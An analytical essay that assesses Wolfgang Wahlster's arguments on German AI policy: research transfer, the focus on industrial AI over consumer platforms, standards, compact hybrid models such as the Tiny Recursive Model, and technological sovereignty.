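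Germany as a whole does well on Bitkom's preferred measure of transfer, the number of AI papers written jointly by universities and companies. It ranked fourth from 2014 to 2018, behind the United States, China and Britain. Joint papers are evidence that universities and companies cooperate, but not that the work leads to products people buy. The centres' leaders also blamed poor commercial results on cautious investors, a shortage of trained staff and too little interest in founding companies, none of which a research institute can fix alone.

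The two models have since moved closer together. When permanent funding began, the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, said transfer was another important task of the university centres. According to idw, DFKI passed an evaluation in late 2022 that looked ahead seven years and took into account that it was the only centre with industrial co-financing. Wahlster had welcomed more basic research at the centres in 2019, so his call for tandem projects was not an argument against them. It is still unclear whether his model produces more for the same money, because nobody seems to have compared the products, start-ups and trained researchers that DFKI and the university centres deliver per euro.

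## Where to compete, and technological sovereignty

Wahlster wanted Germany to choose its markets instead of trying to match American and Chinese companies everywhere. In the 2020 interview by Rückert and Wahlster, he said Germany was weak in AI for consumers, for example on online shopping platforms, which Amazon and Alibaba dominate internationally. He considered heavy investment there no longer worthwhile because Germany could not catch up with the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud computing and online platforms on a global scale. He said Germany should concentrate on its strengths in business and research.

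He saw these strengths in industrial AI, which he described as AI for planning and controlling production, for robots and for systems that assist workers. He claimed a lead of two to three years over China and the United States in this field. He also named business software, from companies such as SAP and Software AG, and collaborative robots, which work alongside people.

### The retreat from consumer platforms

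Wahlster did not explain why Germany could not catch up, but the usual reason is that a shopping platform becomes more useful as more buyers and sellers join, so a newcomer has to offer something much better to draw them away. He limited his claim to the global level, which leaves room for a platform that serves only Germany or Europe.

In 2022, Wahlster gave a different reason for Germany's gaps in AI. He and Christoph Winterhalter, who heads the German standards institute DIN, signed the foreword to DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that other nations led in some uses of AI, but mostly "for a very good reason". They said Germany did not work on AI surveillance of civilians, and did not want or fund research on ubiquitous personalised advertising or fully autonomous weapons. They did not list online retail, so the case for leaving that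 market still rests on his 2020 argument.

Wahlster's slides for a talk in September 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), compare the priorities of Germany, the United States and China. Germany's list evidently has production, logistics, business customers, autonomous systems, language technology and team robotics. Advertising, consumer business and computing clusters seem to belong to the American list, and online retail, smart cities and the control of social networks to the Chinese one. He put the word "Koopetition", a blend of cooperation and competition, beside the lists.

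Leaving the consumer market to other companies gave them income they could spend on data centres, which they now rent to industry. Wahlster did not mention this drawback in the interview. *Das KI-Momentum ergreifen* (2025), a paper from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), names DeepL, Aleph Alpha and Mistral as world-class European model developers, but concludes that Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft effectively control the hardware and cloud services in Europe. A German machine builder can stay out of Amazon's retail business and still depend on Amazon for computing. Wahlster was probably right that a German rival to Amazon's shop would have failed in 2020, but he treated the consumer and industrial markets as more separate than they are.

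### How far ahead is German industrial AI?

A lead of two to three years should show up in sales, patents or the share of factories that use AI, but Wahlster gave no figures for any of these. His example of a medium-sized company investing in AI was CEWE, which makes photo products and has its own AI laboratory.

In the 2022 foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter still called Germany the clear leader in industrial AI and said that colleagues in the United States and China confirmed it. They noted that Germany had the highest robot density in Europe and that German developers had brought the first collaborative robots to market. But they also wrote that the task now was to transfer the lead into industrial practice, which implies that the lead was still mainly in research. This is a smaller claim than Wahlster made in 2020, when he defined industrial AI by its use in production.

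They judged public funding in much the same way. The strategy had brought German researchers a "golden age", and relative to population even the American and Chinese governments hardly offered as many long-term funding opportunities. Wahlster was therefore probably also thinking of population when he praised German funding in 2020. They wrote that the country now had to turn the investment into economic value.

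Comparing robot density within Europe does not show whether Germany leads China, which installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. KUKA, the best-known German robot maker, has belonged to the Chinese appliance group Midea since 2017. Installation figures measure how many robots factories buy, not how much AI the robots use, so German researchers could still be ahead on the software. But Chinese developers have far more factories where they can test theirs.

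Wahlster's 2024 slides include one hard result, a German lead in robot football. They list ten world championships and a combined score of 76–0 over eight matches in Bordeaux in 2023. Robots have to perceive, plan and cooperate to play football, so this record is respectable evidence of research strength in team robotics, though not of sales.

Others describe the lead in industrial AI as still to be won. In the Plattform Lernende Systeme collection, Morik calls German companies hesitant to use AI commercially. Fraunhofer thinks Germany can gain a unique position in industrial AI if it builds a strong ecosystem for data and AI. The federal government wants more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers to use AI in their core processes by 2029, so it presumably thought fewer than half did in 2026.

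The claim of a research lead is therefore plausible, but the only support for the figure of two to three years is Wahlster's own statement. He does not repeat the figure in his late 2025 text, where he hopes that Germany can "leap ahead of the next wave".

### Standards and the market

Wahlster relied heavily on standards to turn research into sales. He said in 2020 that whoever sets the standards in AI later rules the market, and that this was why Germany had been the first country to draw up a standardisation roadmap. DIN and DKE, its counterpart for electrical and information technology, prepared the roadmap for the economics ministry, and Wahlster chaired the steering group. When work began, he told DIN (2019) that the roadmap would list existing standards and rank the missing ones by urgency, especially those on the quality, traceability, explainability and reliability of AI.

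About 300 experts contributed to the first edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They identified more than 70 gaps and made five recommendations. One was for common data models, so that the AI systems of different companies in a supply chain can work together. A small supplier could then sell one product to many customers without adapting it to each one's system. Another was for a national programme of reproducible tests that could lead to certificates for AI systems. Wahlster thought industry needed certificates too, because stricter product liability exposed companies to claims over faulty systems.

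Wahlster said that regulation should increase with the possible harm, and that a chatbot that recommends recipes needs no certificate. By 2024 he was warning more sharply against overregulation, with a slide that called it an "unfair race" between German AI entrepreneurs and American and Chinese hyperscalers.

Standards can help a company that already meets them while its rivals have to redesign their products. Under the EU's AI Act they also reach foreign suppliers, because the law applies to any AI system offered in the European market, as Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, explains in the Plattform Lernende Systeme collection. But an American or Chinese company that meets the standard may sell in Europe too. Wahlster puts the standard before the market, but a company that already leads the market can also set a standard without a committee, when enough customers build their software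 around its interfaces.

The known results mostly concern preparation rather than markets. The second edition drew on over 570 experts and listed 116 gaps. In a later brochure, DIN counted 316 AI specialists whom the follow-up work had introduced to standardisation. This is evidence that German experts took part, but testing Wahlster's rule would require market shares from before and after a standard took effect.

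### Small models and hybrid AI

Wahlster's contribution to the Plattform Lernende Systeme collection, "Compact, hybrid and autonomous", adds a technical reason for concentrating on industry. He sees a new wave of AI in which several small language models replace one very large one. He writes that the small models use less energy and are usually faster, cheaper and easier to administer. They are also less likely to produce made-up facts, because each covers a limited field. He attributes many of a large model's errors to confusion between similar subjects from very different fields.

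He wants to combine such models with symbolic methods like knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked concepts. He says AI research has swung between symbolic and numerical methods for fifty years, and that leading researchers now broadly agree that the best systems often combine the two. This matters particularly in factories, because symbolic components make results easier to explain. A system can also check before releasing an output whether it would be misunderstood or fail to have the intended effect.

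Wahlster calls the "autonomous" part agentic AI. Such a system perceives a situation, plans how to reach a goal and acts, handing parts of the task to other agents where necessary. He wants developers to train models for this on tables, measurement series, action sequences and process models as well as texts. The non-text data are the most important for large German users such as SAP, Siemens, Telekom and the Schwarz retail group, and for most medium-sized firms.

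The argument about company data is the best part of Wahlster's case. An American company can copy the public web but needs permission to copy a machine builder's sensor records. Morik agrees that German company data are very valuable, though she expects them to improve *large* language models for industrial uses. If she is right, the data are an advantage whatever the size of the model.

Companies still have to make the data available, and they are often reluctant to share what their competitors could use. The government's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), its plan for AI under the High-Tech Agenda, calls data a current bottleneck and describes sharing them between companies for industrial models as a challenge. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Hybride KI* lists problems with hybrid AI itself: complexity, a lack of guidelines for building such systems and a shortage of benchmarks.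 Without benchmarks, buyers have little way to check whether a hybrid system is better than a purely neural one.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Wahlster's main example of a compact system is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). He writes that it has seven million parameters, less than 0.01 per cent of the number in many large language models, yet beats them in tests of general intelligence. He attributes this to its design, which refines an answer in repeated loops "instead of relying on huge amounts of data and computing power".

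The figures are correct. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported scores of 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, higher than most language models at the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both tests use visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

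TRM starts with the puzzle x, a provisional answer y and a working state z. The network first updates z several times, using x, y and the current z. It then uses y and the new z to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's ARC competition. Because one two-layer network does all of this, it needs few parameters and can correct earlier mistakes. The TRM paper won first prize in the competition.

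ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, retrained the model from the published code and got somewhat lower scores, 40 and 6.2 per cent, at a cost of $1.76 and $2.10 per puzzle (ARC Prize). According to the abstract of *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), about 11 percentage points of the model's performance came from running 1,000 samples and taking a majority vote. The model also receives an identifier for each puzzle. When the researchers replaced it with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero.

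So TRM relies on having learned something about the particular puzzle, and it needs more training for a new one. Although the model has few parameters, its original training, on many altered versions of the ARC puzzles, took far more computing than the competition allowed, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). The paper's solution was to train the model beforehand on 1,280 public puzzles, for 48 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, and then adapt it to the new ones. A university department could still manage that, which supports Wahlster's point about cost.

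But TRM is not a small language model, and it cannot hold a conversation or write a maintenance report. Teuken-7B, a German open-source language model that Morik mentions, has about a thousand times as many parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that TRM can give only one fixed answer to each question, whereas many questions have several good answers. A comparable network might suit an industrial problem with a fixed format and one correct solution, but somebody would have to test that on industrial data. TRM shows that a clever design can outperform larger models, in this case those of 2025, on a narrow class of problems. It does not show whether small language models can do the work Wahlster has in mind.

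### What the High-Tech Agenda took up

Wahlster built his proposal on the High-Tech Agenda, the federal programme for key technologies, which gives AI priority. He expected work in 2026 to include a research roadmap for compact, hybrid and autonomous industrial models. The government issued its AI roadmap in May 2026, and much of it matches what he wanted. The government wants at least three AI systems for specific fields by 2029, and it wants Germany to be the lead market for industrial AI by 2030. It plans to support AI robotics, research on hybrid methods and work on standards. It also plans to make public administration an "anchor customer" for German and European AI. This is close to Wahlster's 2020 idea that the state should buy more innovation, but it doesn't include his rule of choosing the most innovative bid.

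However, the government did not adopt his doubts about size. It also wants at least three European frontier laboratories by 2028 and a frontier model developed in Germany or with German participation by 2030. An AI gigafactory is to open in Germany in 2028, and computing capacity for AI and scientific supercomputing is to at least quadruple by 2030. None of the milestones is specifically for small language models. As of December 2026, the milestones are still targets, and all federal measures depend on available budget funds.

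The two approaches could complement each other, since engineers often make small models by shrinking or adapting large ones. But they also compete for the same specialists and money, and the roadmap does not rank them.

### Technological sovereignty

Technological sovereignty means that a state or region has assured access to the key technologies it needs, because it either makes them or can buy them without one-sided dependence. Some definitions put more weight on making these technologies. For example, the definition in *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026) includes the ability of the state, business and society to develop and use key digital technologies themselves.

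Wahlster seldom uses terms like "technological sovereignty", and no definition of it by him is known. In the foreword to the 2020 standards roadmap, he and Winterhalter wrote that standardisation contributes decisively to "technical sovereignty", but they did not define the term. The word "sovereignty" does not appear in the interview of the same year. In his text of late 2025, he mentions only "user sovereignty", presumably meaning users' control over the systems they use.

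Wahlster's position has implications for technological sovereignty, though he does not spell them out. A country that specialises in industrial AI and buys large models abroad is secure as long as its suppliers need its products about as much as it needs theirs. Small models reduce this dependence because a company can run them on its own computers, although the chips would usually still be foreign.

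Wahlster still prefers large models for systems that answer questions on any subject, provided the models remain freely available to end users, become more trustworthy and easier to explain, and guarantee user sovereignty. He does not say what Germany should do if a supplier or a foreign government ends that availability.

### The case for European models and computing

Fritzi Köhler-Geib, a board member of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, addresses this risk in the bank's *Interview with Fritzi Köhler-Geib*. She says that the US administration ordered the American company Anthropic's latest models to be blocked for the rest of the world. She argues that if Europe has no access to models with such capabilities, it has to develop its own. It is unclear whether the order still applies in December 2026. Even a temporary block would matter to a company that had built its production around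 one of these models, and it would breach the first of Wahlster's conditions.

She also says that Europe is behind the United States and China in large models. That is still true in December 2026, when the strongest public models are American and the best downloadable ones are Chinese. Europe was already behind in 2024. *AI sovereignty* (2025), by the consultancy Roland Berger, counted 40 major models from the United States that year, 15 from China and three from Europe.

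The economist Monika Schnitzer makes a similar case for computing. In an interview published by FAZ Konferenzen (2026), she says that Europe has 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity but 20 per cent of its economic output. She wants European capacity both for speed and because sensitive, security-related applications should be in European hands. Europe's share of capacity would have to quadruple to match its share of output. Even if every European country copied Germany's plan to quadruple AI capacity by 2030, Europe would fall short as long as the rest of the world kept building too.

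Köhler-Geib and her co-authors take Airbus as their model in the English version of their paper, published by the Bundesbank (2026). A Franco-German consortium founded Airbus in 1970, when Europe had fallen behind in aviation, and by the 1990s it was an established global competitor. Its success is encouraging, but it took about two decades. An airliner also stays on sale for many years, while a leading AI model can be out of date within months, so a European developer would have to catch up and then keep spending to stay level.

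The Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a German commission on competition and AI, is also sceptical of sovereignty policy. It warns that reflexive state protection is no substitute for entrepreneurial courage. It defines sovereignty as self-determined action and rejects isolation, but it too wants Germany to catch up in cloud services and high-performance computing. It counts about €12 billion of investment in large data centre projects in 2025. Like Wahlster, the commission dislikes heavy regulation, but it does not share his doubts about the need for more hardware.

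How much Germany needs its own frontier model depends on what its companies will use AI for. If most of the value comes from inspecting parts, planning production and controlling robots, specialised models may be enough, and Wahlster's plan is far cheaper than building a frontier model. If general models become better at these tasks too, companies without access to them will fall behind even in their own specialities. Access to several foreign suppliers, European computing capacity and open models that companies can run themselves would reduce that risk and cost less than a European frontier laboratory.
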